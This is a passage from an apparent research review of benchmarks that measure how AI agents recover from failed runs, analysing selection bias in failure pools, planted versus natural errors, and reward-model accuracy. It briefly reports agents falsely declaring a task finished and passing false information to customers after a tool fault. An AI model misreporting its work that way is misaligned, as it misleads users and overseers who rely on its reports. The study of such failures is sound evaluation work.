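For example, take 100 tasks, half of them easy and half hard. A strong agent fails 5% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones, and a weak agent fails 50% and 95%. Both recover from 60% of their failures on easy tasks and 20% of their failures on hard tasks. On average the strong agent fails 2.5 easy tasks and 30 hard ones, so easy tasks make up 7.7% of its pool. The weak agent fails 25 easy tasks and 47.5 hard ones, so easy tasks make up 34.5% of its pool. Their self-takeover scores are

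Strong agent: 0.077 × 60% + 0.923 × 20% ≈ 23%

Weak agent: 0.345 × 60% + 0.655 × 20% ≈ 34%

The weak agent appears 11 points better at recovering, although the two are equally good at it. A developer could see the same effect after improving a model. If the new version stops failing easy tasks, its recovery score can fall even though it handles each kind of failure as well as before.

The rule for admitting a task to the pool also changes the scores. The table shows the scores of the same two agents under three rules, assuming that repeated runs of a task succeed or fail independently.

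| A task enters the pool if the agent fails it | Easy tasks in strong agent's pool | Strong agent's score | Easy tasks in weak agent's pool | Weak agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its only run | 7.7% | 23% | 34.5% | 34% |
| In three runs out of three | 0.1% | 20% | 12.7% | 25% |
| In at least one run out of 16 | 35.9% | 34% | 50.0% | 40% |

A strict rule, such as requiring three failures in a row, removes nearly all the easy tasks, because an agent that fails a task 5% of the time has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of failing it three times in a row. Xie and colleagues use a loose rule for ReTerm's training queue, which lets in most easy tasks because a task needs only one failure in 16 attempts to become a recovery task. That suits training, but a recovery rate measured on such a queue would look high because of the easy tasks.

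### Three failures out of three

Hu and colleagues use the strict rule for OS-RecoveryEval. They keep the attempt with the highest partial score on the checklist from each set of three failed attempts. This probably makes recovery easier, since more of the work is already done. For example, the Kimi-K3 run that ended with a guess at the user's usual meal had already earned 83% of the available score.

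GPT 5.5 supplied only 27 failures and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B supplied 167, out of the same 184 tasks. The 27 are presumably much harder on average, so the two self-takeover scores don't measure the same thing. Hu and colleagues say of the two best agents that GPT 5.5's pool contains "harder residual faults" than Claude Opus 4.8's. GPT 5.5 has the better clean-start score but a slightly lower recovery rate, 15 out of 69 against 33 out of 139. The gap is too small to need an explanation, though harder failures could account for it. Running each model on the other's failures would test whether they do, but Hu and colleagues report no such runs.

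The strict rule may have changed this pool very little. The six agents made 3,312 clean-start attempts, of which about 1,914 failed, judging by their published success rates. The 619 tasks in the pool account for 1,857 of these failures, at three each. If the success rates come from the same attempts, at most about 57 failed runs, or 3%, came from tasks that an agent sometimes passed. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would get its score of 9.2% if it passed 17 tasks every time and failed the other 167 every time.

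This consistency is surprising for agents whose choices vary from run to run. It would mean that OS-RecoveryEval's pool is hard mainly because of the tasks and the agents, and that a single-failure rule would have produced nearly the same pool. The rule would matter much more on a benchmark with more variable results.

### Which agents supply the failures

The test sets differ widely in where their failures come from:

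| Test set | Source agents | Failures or cases from each source |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery-Bench, first version | 1 | All from gpt-4o-mini |
| GUI-RobustEval | 12 | Not published |
| AndroidFlux, 80 human-verified cases | 6 | 22, 14, 11, 11, 11 and 11 |
| AndroidFlux, 312 detector-labelled cases | 21 | From 1 to 72 |
| OS-RecoveryEval | 6 | From 27 to 167 failures |

In OS-RecoveryEval, the three smaller open-weight models supply 1,867 of the 2,250 takeover states (83%), so they dominate any figure that pools all the states. The pooled recovery rate without hints is 4.5%, but the average of the six agents' separate rates is 10.5%. With the location hint, the two figures are 10.0% and 21.4%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and report the three stronger models separately. Those three recover from 18.0% of their states without a hint, compared with 1.8% for the other three.

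The larger AndroidFlux set is uneven for a different reason. Lim and colleagues explain that their detector finds more usable errors in the runs of weaker or wordier models. Gemini Flash 3.0, GUI-Owl-32B and two runs of Gemma-4-31B supply 212 of the 312 cases, while 11 of the 21 sources supply five or fewer each. Weakness alone can't explain these differences, since GUI-Owl-32B passed 75 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks from a clean start and supplied 49 cases, while Qwen3-VL-2B passed 33 and supplied 24.

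The detector also affects which failures are selected, because only the errors it finds reach the next stage. It found 70.1% of the errors that people had marked in Qwen3-VL-2B's runs, but only 37.8% of those in Mobile-Agent-v3-32B's. Lim and colleagues suggest that weaker models make blunter errors, which are easier to detect. If so, a pool built this way would contain too many obvious mistakes. To include detection in the selection formula, a researcher would multiply each w_k × f_k by the chance that the detector finds an error of that type.

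One large source can also change the apparent mix of errors. Gemini Flash 3.0 supplied 72 of the 312 cases, and the detector labelled 55 of them as stagnation, meaning the agent kept repeating a failed action. Stagnation makes up 47% of the whole set but 38% of the cases from other sources. In the smaller set, where people assigned the labels, only 4 of Gemini's 22 errors were stagnation. Gemini's high stagnation count in the full set may therefore come from the detector as much as from Gemini.

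Letta avoided an uneven mix by taking every failure from gpt-4o-mini. All five target models then face the same states, and none of them has to repair its own mistakes. But the pool consists of tasks that a weak 2024 model failed, including some that a strong model would rarely fail. In the worked example, both agents would score 34% on the weak agent's failures and 23% on the strong agent's. A target can score well on a weak model's failures because many of the tasks are easy for it, and this problem grows as the pool ages.

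Bu and colleagues name the 12 source agents for GUI-RobustEval but don't publish how many cases each one supplied. GUI-Owl-7B, OpenCUA-7B and OpenCUA-32B are both sources and targets, so their scores include some self-takeovers, but a reader can't tell how many without the counts.

The source of the failures doesn't always have the effect that the worked example predicts. The model that Hu and colleagues trained with ReRail recovered from 10.3% of the states left by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 12.7% of those left by EvoCUA-32B and 14.9% of those left by Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 is by far the strongest of the three, so its failures should have come from the hardest tasks, yet the trained model recovered from its failures most often. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. A strong agent may also leave more finished work when it fails, which would partly offset the difficulty of the task. The worked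 example ignores this possibility because it assumes that recovery depends only on the type of task.

### Tasks that drop out before the test

A pool of failures can distort comparisons between agents even when it comes from several sources. The human-verified AndroidFlux set, for example, covers only the 80 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks that yielded a usable error. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which supplied none of the errors, passed 45 of these 80 tasks from a clean start (56%) and 32 of the 36 excluded tasks (89%), so requiring a usable error removed mostly easy tasks.

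Omitting the 36 tasks also affected some agents much more than others. The small model Qwen3-VL-4B passed 30 of the omitted tasks but only 21 of the 80 that remained, which lowered its clean-start score from 44% to 26%. The MobileRun framework's score fell only from 82% to 79%. The gap between them grew from 38 points to about 53, though neither system changed. Qwen3-VL-4B's score may have dropped partly because it was a source agent, and some tasks entered the pool because of its errors.

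Researchers remove failures that are hard to label, as well as those that don't replay. Annotators can most easily find the decisive step in a run with one clear mistake. If researchers drop runs with several tangled mistakes, the remaining failures may be easier to repair than typical ones.

OS-RecoveryEval offers a hint of this effect. When Hu and colleagues broke down the results at depth 0 by type of error, they left out 32 failures whose errors spanned several types. Even with the location hint, agents recovered from none of these 32, compared with 86 of the other 587. If the 32 had been equally easy to repair, the chance of no recoveries would have been less than 1%. But some of the difference may be due to which agents the failures came from. The two weakest models recovered from only about 3% of their states at that depth with the hint, so if all 32 failures came from them, no recoveries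 would be unsurprising.

Lim and colleagues exclude runs from AndroidFlux if their only error is at the first or last step. An error at the last step is often a false report that the task is finished. In OS-RecoveryEval, stopping too early accounts for 10.8% of root causes and belongs to the termination category, from which agents almost never recovered. AndroidFlux therefore omits many failures of a kind that agents find hard to repair. These failures would be hard to include, because once an agent has declared the task complete, there is no later step at which another agent could take over.

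### What disappears at greater depths

A deep takeover requires many steps after the mistake before the error becomes explicit. The web service run from the opening example would supply cases at depths 0 and 5 but not at depth 10, because the missing database becomes apparent six steps after the overwrite and the run ends three steps later.

In OS-RecoveryEval, only 180 of the 619 failures last to depth 25, and the stronger agents' runs drop out fastest. GPT 5.5 falls from 27 cases to 2, while OpenCUA-72B falls from 166 to 63. The three smaller open-weight models account for 78% of the cases at depth 0 and 89% at depth 25.

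Because weaker agents supply more of the deeper cases, the pooled recovery rate would have fallen from 7.8% at depth 0 to 5.9% at depth 20 even if every agent had kept its depth-0 recovery rate. The observed rate at depth 20 is 2.0%, so the changing mix of agents accounts for about a third of the decline.

There may be a similar shift within each agent's own failures. Annotators marked an error as explicit at the step where the source agent first recognised that it had failed. A self-takeover at depth 20 therefore uses a mistake that the same model had overlooked for 20 steps. If an agent had a 10% chance per step of noticing each of half its mistakes and a 1% chance of noticing each of the others, the more noticeable mistakes would make up only 13% of those still unnoticed after 20 steps. Its recovery rate would fall with depth even if waiting longer did no extra damage, because more of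 the remaining mistakes would be ones it rarely notices.

The published figures allow only a rough check. Execution errors usually show on the next screen, so they should disappear early. But they make up 19.1% of the failures and 18.3% of all takeover states, so their share is almost as large at greater depths. Any shift towards hidden mistakes must therefore be mostly within the error categories.

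### Failures that were bad luck

Some failures reveal little about an agent's limits. If an agent that passes a task 70% of the time fails it once, another attempt will probably succeed. If such a failure enters the pool, the agent may "recover" just by doing the task the way it usually does.

Chance failures could be common on OSWorld, the benchmark behind GUI-RobustEval. Bu and colleagues report that the source agent OpenCUA-32B passed 34.1% of the tasks on average but only 15.5% in all four runs. The other 18.6 points must come from tasks that it passed one, two or three times out of four. These tasks account for between 9% and 85% of its failed runs, depending on how often it passed them. GUI-RobustEval doesn't require a source agent to fail a task repeatedly, so its pool may well contain many chance failures.

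Requiring three failures reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the worked example, the strong agent passes each hard task 40% of the time, yet on average it fails 22% of them three times in a row. At the usual 95% confidence limit, three failures out of three are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. The rule also discards weaknesses that show up only occasionally. An agent that deletes the wrong file in one run out of five has a serious problem, but it would fail the same task three times in a row less than 1% of the time.

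### Giving every agent the same failures

The most direct remedy for the self-takeover problem is to start every target agent from the same pool of failures. The two agents in the worked example would then get equal scores on either pool, as they should. The scores would still depend on whose failures are in the pool, so they can rank agents but can't measure how often each would recover in its own work.

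Even a shared pool of failures can favour one side if one of the methods being compared helped to create it. The AgentRewind comparison, for example, continued from identical failed states with and without rewinding. To create those states, Zhuang and colleagues ran an agent that could not rewind until repeated failures ended its run. Both continuing agents received the same record of the failure and the same instruction to work out what had gone wrong, and the one with rewinding was also told that it could go back.

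This design rules out differences between the starting states. But the pool contains only states from which going forward had already failed repeatedly, and the agent without rewinding had to go forward again. The 8% and 30% success rates therefore show that rewinding helps after forward repair has failed, and may overstate its advantage across a wider range of errors. Adding states in which an agent with rewinding had failed would make the comparison fairer.

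Balancing the number of failures taken from each agent prevents one agent's habits from dominating the pool. Full balance isn't always possible, because if only one agent failed a task, the failure has to come from that agent. Lim and colleagues balanced the 80 human-verified cases as far as they could, but Gemini Flash 3.0 still supplied twice as many as each of four other agents. Taking equal numbers also gives a strong agent's rare failures the same weight as a weak agent's frequent ones, so the result doesn't describe the mix of failures that any real group of users would see.

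A full matrix, in which every source's failures go to every target, separates the effects of source and target. But in the AndroidFlux matrix, each source supplied different tasks, which makes the sources harder to compare. Researchers could fix this by using only tasks that every source failed, but those are harder than average. In the worked example, if the two agents fail independently within each type, easy tasks make up only 4% of their shared failures. Both agents would then score about 22%, lower than on either agent's own pool.

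The matrix also requires many runs. Testing six agents once on each of 65 cases takes 390 runs, and 65 cases still leaves few for each source.

### Accounting for task difficulty

Researchers need new clean-start runs to measure how much an error lowers an agent's success rate on a failure pool. Under the three-failures rule, an agent's original success rate on its own pool is zero by definition, so subtracting the recovery rate from zero would make every error look harmless or even helpful.

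The new runs would also show how many failures were bad luck. In the worked example, with one run per task, the strong agent would complete 44% of its failed tasks by starting again, and the weak agent 21%. The drop in success rate due to the error, C = S − R, is 44 − 23 = 21 points for the strong agent and 21 − 34 = −13 points for the weak one. The weak agent does better from the failure state than from a fresh start because it starts with work already done that it usually can't do itself. The two agents are still equally likely to recover from any given type of failure. C measures how much an error lowers each agent's success rate, but it doesn't put their recovery rates on the same scale.

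Reporting results separately by difficulty corrects this bias. Both agents in the example would score 60% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, showing that they recover equally well. A researcher could then weight the two results by the share of each type in ordinary use. But strong agents rarely fail on easy tasks. Estimating the 60% figure to within 10 points either way would require about 92 such failures, and the strong agent would need about 3,700 clean-start runs to produce them.

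The measure of difficulty also needs to be independent of the recovery results. Lim and colleagues divided their 312 cases into four difficulty groups to check whether supplying an action becomes more useful, relative to going back a step, when errors come later in a run. The shift went in the same direction in all four groups, ranging from 7.9 to 20.4 points, although the intervals excluded zero only in the hardest and easiest groups. But they defined difficulty by how often their 18 models succeeded after the error. A case could therefore count as hard because the task was hard, because the mistake did a lot of damage, or because the state was beyond repair. Results from agents outside the test that start the task clean would isolate the difficulty of the task.

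### Following the same cases to greater depths

Researchers can remove the effect of thinning by comparing depths using only the runs that supply a case at every depth. OS-RecoveryEval has 180 such runs. Hu and colleagues used them to compare depths 20 and 25 but don't report how often agents recovered from the same runs at depth 0. That figure would show how much recovery declines when the mix of agents and mistakes stays fixed. It would still describe an unusual group, because the 180 runs are only 29% of the failures, all involve mistakes that went unrecognised for at least 25 steps, and 161 come from the three smaller open-weight models.

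Lim and colleagues tested takeovers three and five steps before the error, but many errors occur too early in the run for this. They kept all 65 replayed cases in each condition and used a clean start when there were too few steps before the error. This happened in 26 cases in the three-step condition and 44 in the five-step condition. They recommend looking separately at the cases that allow a true takeover, but only 21 of these remain at five steps.

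Keeping the tasks the same doesn't guarantee comparable conditions. Gemini Flash 3.0 passed only 5 of the 65 cases in the five-step condition, but it had passed 40% of the 80 human-verified tasks in the main clean-start run. At that rate, it would have passed about 18 of the 44 clean starts alone. Something other than the starting point probably differed between the two sets of runs, and matching the cases can't correct for that.

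## Natural errors compared with planted errors and with ordinary runs

Natural failures take a lot of work to collect, label and rebuild. Two easier ways to study recovery are to plant errors and to count the repairs that agents make in ordinary runs.

Finding out whether natural and planted errors give different results would require restoring both kinds for the same agent, matched by task, step and type, and comparing the recovery rates. None of the groups behind the test sets above has published this comparison. The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns what models learn from each kind of error.

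There are reasons to expect agents to recover differently from planted errors than from natural ones. To plant the overwrite in the web service example, an experimenter would take a run in which the agent correctly adds a line at step 6 and swap in the command that replaces the whole file. The ruined file would be the same as in the natural failure, but the history would differ. In the natural run, the agent's reasoning treats the command as adding a line, and may continue to do so after the damage is done. In the planted run, the agent's reasoning describes one command and the record shows another, which could make the error easier to notice.

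### Training on human errors and agent errors

Bu and colleagues compared corrections of natural agent errors with corrections of human errors. The human examples come from AgentNet, a set of recorded desktop demonstrations in which people sometimes slip and put things right. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four mixtures of 100,000 steps:

| Ordinary steps | Correction steps | Awareness | Success after the error | OSWorld | Passed 4 out of 4 times |
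|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 human | None | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| 90,000 human | 10,000 human | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% | 8.4% |
| 90,000 human | 10,000 agent | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% | 11.6% |
| 90,000 agent | 10,000 agent | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% | 14.1% |

Replacing the human corrections with agent corrections raised OSWorld success from 16.1% to 18.8%, a gain of about ten tasks, and raised success after an error from 11.5% to 19.5%. Replacing the other 90,000 steps as well raised OSWorld success by about the same amount again, but raised success after an error by only 2.6 points. The correction steps therefore seem to particularly affect recovery.

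Neither set of errors was planted, so this experiment can't show that natural errors are better than planted ones. It also can't isolate the effect of the errors' source, because the corrections differed too. People corrected their own slips, while the strong model Qwen3-VL-Plus corrected the agent errors with advice from a second model. The agent corrections also cover longer recoveries. To isolate the source of the errors, the researchers would need to have Qwen3-VL-Plus correct the human mistakes too.

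Lim and colleagues ran a smaller training experiment on phones. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B 2,400 stored decision points, had it propose actions, and used a reward model to score the proposals without carrying them out. One version trained on data from UI-Genie, an earlier phone project. Another trained only on states just after an agent's natural first error. The published percentages fit whole numbers of successes in 65 cases:

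| Training data | Passed from a clean start | Passed after the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 14 |
| UI-Genie only | 15 | 11 |
| Natural error states only | 12 | 20 |
| 40% UI-Genie, 35% error states, 25% states one step earlier | 18 | 17 |

Training on error states alone gave the most recoveries, though it didn't help from a clean start. Newcombe's method gives a confidence interval of −1 to +28 points for its advantage over UI-Genie data after an error, so chance could still explain the difference. Many of UI-Genie's decision points come from correct demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't compare planted error states with natural ones. A fairer reading is that a model needs some practice in states where something has already gone wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether planted errors could supply that practice with less effort.

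### Planted errors in reasoning chains

The clearest evidence against planted errors comes from written reasoning without a computer environment. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach three small models to catch their own mistakes. They used versions of Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles.

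The researchers replaced some steps in correct solutions with wrong ones. After each wrong step, they inserted "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The training taught the models to write the admission and the correction but did not reward them for writing the mistake. A fifth of the training examples contained one to four planted errors, and the rest contained none.

This barely improved multiplication accuracy over training on correct solutions alone. On Sudoku, accuracy rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

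To see why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first error and had the trained models continue. Some errors were planted, and others occurred naturally in the output of a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen recognised 94% of the planted errors but 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma recognised 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. Qwen did better on multiplication, recognising 78% of natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the original mistake.

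The planted multiplication errors looked realistic. The researchers drew 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 natural ones, and with every model, at least 95% of the natural errors had an exact match among the planted ones. They report no such check for Sudoku, where Qwen's recognition fell the furthest, so unrealistic planted errors could explain part of that drop.

Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on context in a way that planted ones don't. They planted errors at random, which helps explain this difference. A planted error usually occurs at a step the model could have done correctly, so the model can spot it by redoing the step. A natural error occurs at a step the model finds hard, and redoing it may give the same wrong answer. Qwen's repeated mistakes fit this explanation.

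The same problem would distort a recovery test. Anyone who tested Qwen on Sudoku with only planted errors would have concluded that it catches nearly all its mistakes. But the gap between planted and natural errors would probably be smaller in an ordinary test, because these models had trained on the kind of error the researchers planted.

The result only partly applies to agents. An agent often gets evidence from outside its own reasoning, such as an error message or an unexpected screen, and can notice a mistake without redoing the step. The result should apply best to errors that leave no sign on the screen, such as misreading the task. The desktop studies also found these errors the hardest to repair. Modern agents also use much larger models than these, and many have learned to correct themselves through reinforcement learning on their own attempts.

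Wu and colleagues tried using a language model to plant more natural-looking errors, but the model often flagged its errors as mistakes or produced implausible ones. ReTRACE's detours fall between natural and planted errors, since the agent chooses its own wrong actions but only because the researchers have told it to leave the task.

### Reward models that fail on natural recovery states

Lim and colleagues also trained two reward models on UI-Genie's data and tested how often the models picked the better of two actions. Guessing would be right half the time. The models chose correctly on 90.4% and 91.5% of 1,000 pairs from UI-Genie, but on only 49% and 52% of 100 pairs from AndroidFlux. The researchers take this as a sign that training on planted errors doesn't teach a model to judge recovery.

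*UI-Genie* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) planted only some of its errors. The researchers had an agent predict the next action at points in recorded demonstrations and counted a prediction as wrong if it didn't match the recorded action, so these mistakes were the agent's own. They planted errors only in whole runs, by cutting a run short, splicing in actions from another task, or adding needless steps at the end. The bigger difference from AndroidFlux may be that the wrong predictions were never carried out, so most of the training data contain no damaged state.

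AndroidFlux also selects its pairs of actions differently. At each restored state, five models each propose an action. The system carries out each proposal, and 12 agents try to finish the task from the resulting state. The better action in a pair is the one after which more agents succeed. Lim and colleagues keep a pair if the number of successful agents differs by at least two, and in half of the kept pairs it differs by exactly two.

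A gap of two can easily be accidental. If two actions were equally good and each agent had a 50% chance of success after either one, the actions' success counts would differ by two or more in 54% of cases. Accidental gaps would be less common if agents nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, but picking the best and worst of several proposals would make them more common. Some of the labels are therefore probably wrong, so even a perfect judge would score below 100%.

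The results suggest that pair selection explains much of the drop. In 28 of the 100 pairs, the run contains no error yet. Each reward model chose correctly in only 17 of these (61%), already a drop of about 30 points. On the 72 pairs that follow an error, the models scored 44% and 49%. The errors may have caused this further drop of 12 to 16 points, but with so few pairs it could also be chance. The interval for the model with the larger further drop is −5 to +35 points.

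Five agents that had not trained on UI-Genie's pairs also did worse on AndroidFlux, so the AndroidFlux pairs are evidently harder in general. When the researchers ranked actions by how likely each agent was to choose them, the agents scored 68% to 75% on UI-Genie and 52% to 60% on AndroidFlux. The reward models' scores fell further, partly because those models had trained on the same kind of data as the UI-Genie test. Training a reward model on natural recovery states would show whether better data solves the problem, but the researchers did not do this.

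This result also makes the training experiment harder to interpret, because one of these reward models scored the proposed actions there, and it can't reliably tell good recovery actions from bad ones. If the gain from natural error states is real, the trained model may have learned something simpler than how to repair a mistake, such as not repeating the last action.

### What planted errors do better

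Planted errors are still useful because the experimenter knows exactly what went wrong and where. With natural failures, annotators have to work this out, and in long runs they often disagree about which step went wrong. An experimenter can also plant the same number of each error type, say 50, whereas GUI-RobustEval's natural failures are spread very unevenly across its 11 types.

Most planted faults in agent tests affect the agent's tools. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points out that ordinary benchmarks such as OSWorld don't control the type of fault, how long it lasts or whether another route to the goal remains. Testers can control all three by planting faults. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also labels each fault by whether a retry can succeed, as it can after a brief timeout but not after an account is suspended. These labels help to distinguish an agent that recovers poorly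 from one that had no way to recover, which is difficult with harvested failures.

Planted faults also allow clean comparisons. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), each faulty run has a matching fault-free run on the same input. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes tests with seven kinds of fault, such as timeouts and malformed outputs, at rates from 0% to 50% per tool step. A fixed fault schedule lets researchers compare recovery methods under the same conditions. Even at 10% per step, a run with five tool steps has a 41% chance of at least one fault. With *AgentCheck* (2026), developers can change an agent and inject the same fault again to check that the fix works.

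Some faults are too rare to harvest from ordinary runs, so researchers plant them. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, researchers flipped two bits in one randomly chosen model weight and left the fault in place for the whole run. They made 6,814 runs on 218 tasks, with and without faults.

Even a planted fault doesn't fully control what the agent faces. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,191 runs with planted faults in customer service tasks. In one type of fault, the agent changes a flight reservation and the tool reports success, but the reservation stays the same. If the agent rereads the reservation only after telling the customer about the change, it has already passed on false information that it might have caught by checking earlier.

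To conclude that an agent ignored contrary evidence, a researcher must know that the evidence appeared before the agent first used the false information. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the planted falsehood and contrary evidence appeared at some point, but the evidence came first in only 17. He and colleagues accept a fault only if some normal sequence of actions could reveal it in time. Tests of natural failures could use the same check when an agent takes over soon after a mistake.

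The main limit of planted tool faults is that they don't test whether an agent can question its own earlier decisions. An agent that retries after a timeout has shown only that it can handle an unreliable tool.

### Self-recovery in ordinary runs

Researchers can use ordinary runs to measure how often agents repair their mistakes, without recreating the failures. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,259 existing runs on desktop and web tasks. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The final count was 1,403 errors, of which the agents repaired 725 (52%). On desktop tasks, two models from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, repaired 46% and 66% of their errors, respectively. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks.

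In 172 of the 725 repairs, the annotators could not find a point where the agent recognised its mistake. This is further evidence that an agent can recover without first showing awareness of its error.

These rates are much higher than those in the replay tests, for two reasons. Duan and colleagues count an error as repaired once its local effect is gone, even if the task later fails. Ordinary runs also include mistakes that agents fix at once, while a pool of failed runs contains mainly mistakes they didn't fix. A recovery rate from harvested failures is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent recovers from mistakes in general.

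The measured recovery rate also depends on how an error is defined and which agent is tested. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports a similar count for the small model Qwen3-8B on customer service and tool-use tasks, with GPT-5.6 Terra as judge, and found that the model later recovered from only 19% of its faulty steps.

Duan and colleagues then asked whether repairs help agents finish. Among 727 runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. The researchers only observed these runs, so the figures don't show that repairs caused the higher completion rate. Easy tasks could make both repair and completion more likely.

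A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that repairing an error doesn't change whether an agent completes the task. Agents complete 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and they repair their errors in 80% of easy runs and 20% of hard runs. Out of 100 easy and 100 hard runs, they repair the errors in 80 easy ones and 20 hard ones, and complete 56 + 2 = 58 of those 100. They leave the errors in the other 20 easy runs and 80 hard runs, and complete 14 + 8 = 22 of those. The gap between 58% and 22% is almost the same as the real one.

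Repairs surely help in many cases, since an agent can't deliver a correct spreadsheet while a wrong figure is still in it, but the data can't show how much they help. A run needs at least two errors to count as partially repaired, so the tasks in that group were probably harder, which would also explain its low rate. To measure the effect of repair, researchers could restore the same error state twice, repair the damage in one copy, and let the agent continue from both.

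The finding that agents learn from their repairs calls for similar caution. After an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of other errors. This difference may have little to do with learning, because the annotators start a new event whenever a repaired error comes back, so an easily repaired mistake can be counted repeatedly among the later errors of the same type.

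### Stored failures as lessons

Researchers can also use natural failures to test whether an agent avoids a mistake after reading about it. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,821 stored episodes from text games, simulated household and science tasks, web shopping and travel planning. An agent reads an episode containing one kind of failure, followed by zero, four or nine episodes without it. The agent then takes over another episode just before the same kind of failure would occur. The failure avoidance rate is the share of cases in which the agent doesn't make the mistake.

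The collection is less natural than a set of failures gathered as they occurred, because people explained an agent's failure and guided it further when it stopped improving. The researchers also discarded repeats of failures they already had. As a result, the collection covers a wider range of mistakes than one agent would make, but it doesn't show how common each mistake is.

Reading past failures usually helped a little. With Qwen3-32B, an agent without memory avoided 30.1% of the target failures in the text games, and the best memory method raised this to 43.1%. For most methods, the benefit shrank considerably after nine unrelated episodes. When the agent had just read a lesson from a different game, every memory method scored lower on the game than the agent without memory.

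Avoiding more known mistakes also doesn't always mean completing more tasks. In BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles, the memory method that won the most games won 33.5% of them but avoided only 14.6% of the target failures. Another method avoided 40.5% of the failures and won 8.9% of the games.

Huang and colleagues also tested how well the models understood the stored failures. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 each detected, located and correctly explained the failure in fewer than 30% of episodes. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided the later failure in 48.5% of cases when their model had done all three, and in 39.6% when it hadn't located the failure. When the model had found the right step but misunderstood the cause, the rate was only about 21%, calculated from the published group sizes. The groups cover different tasks, so these rates don't prove that a wrong explanation does harm,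 but they fit Letta's finding that a misleading history can be worse than none.
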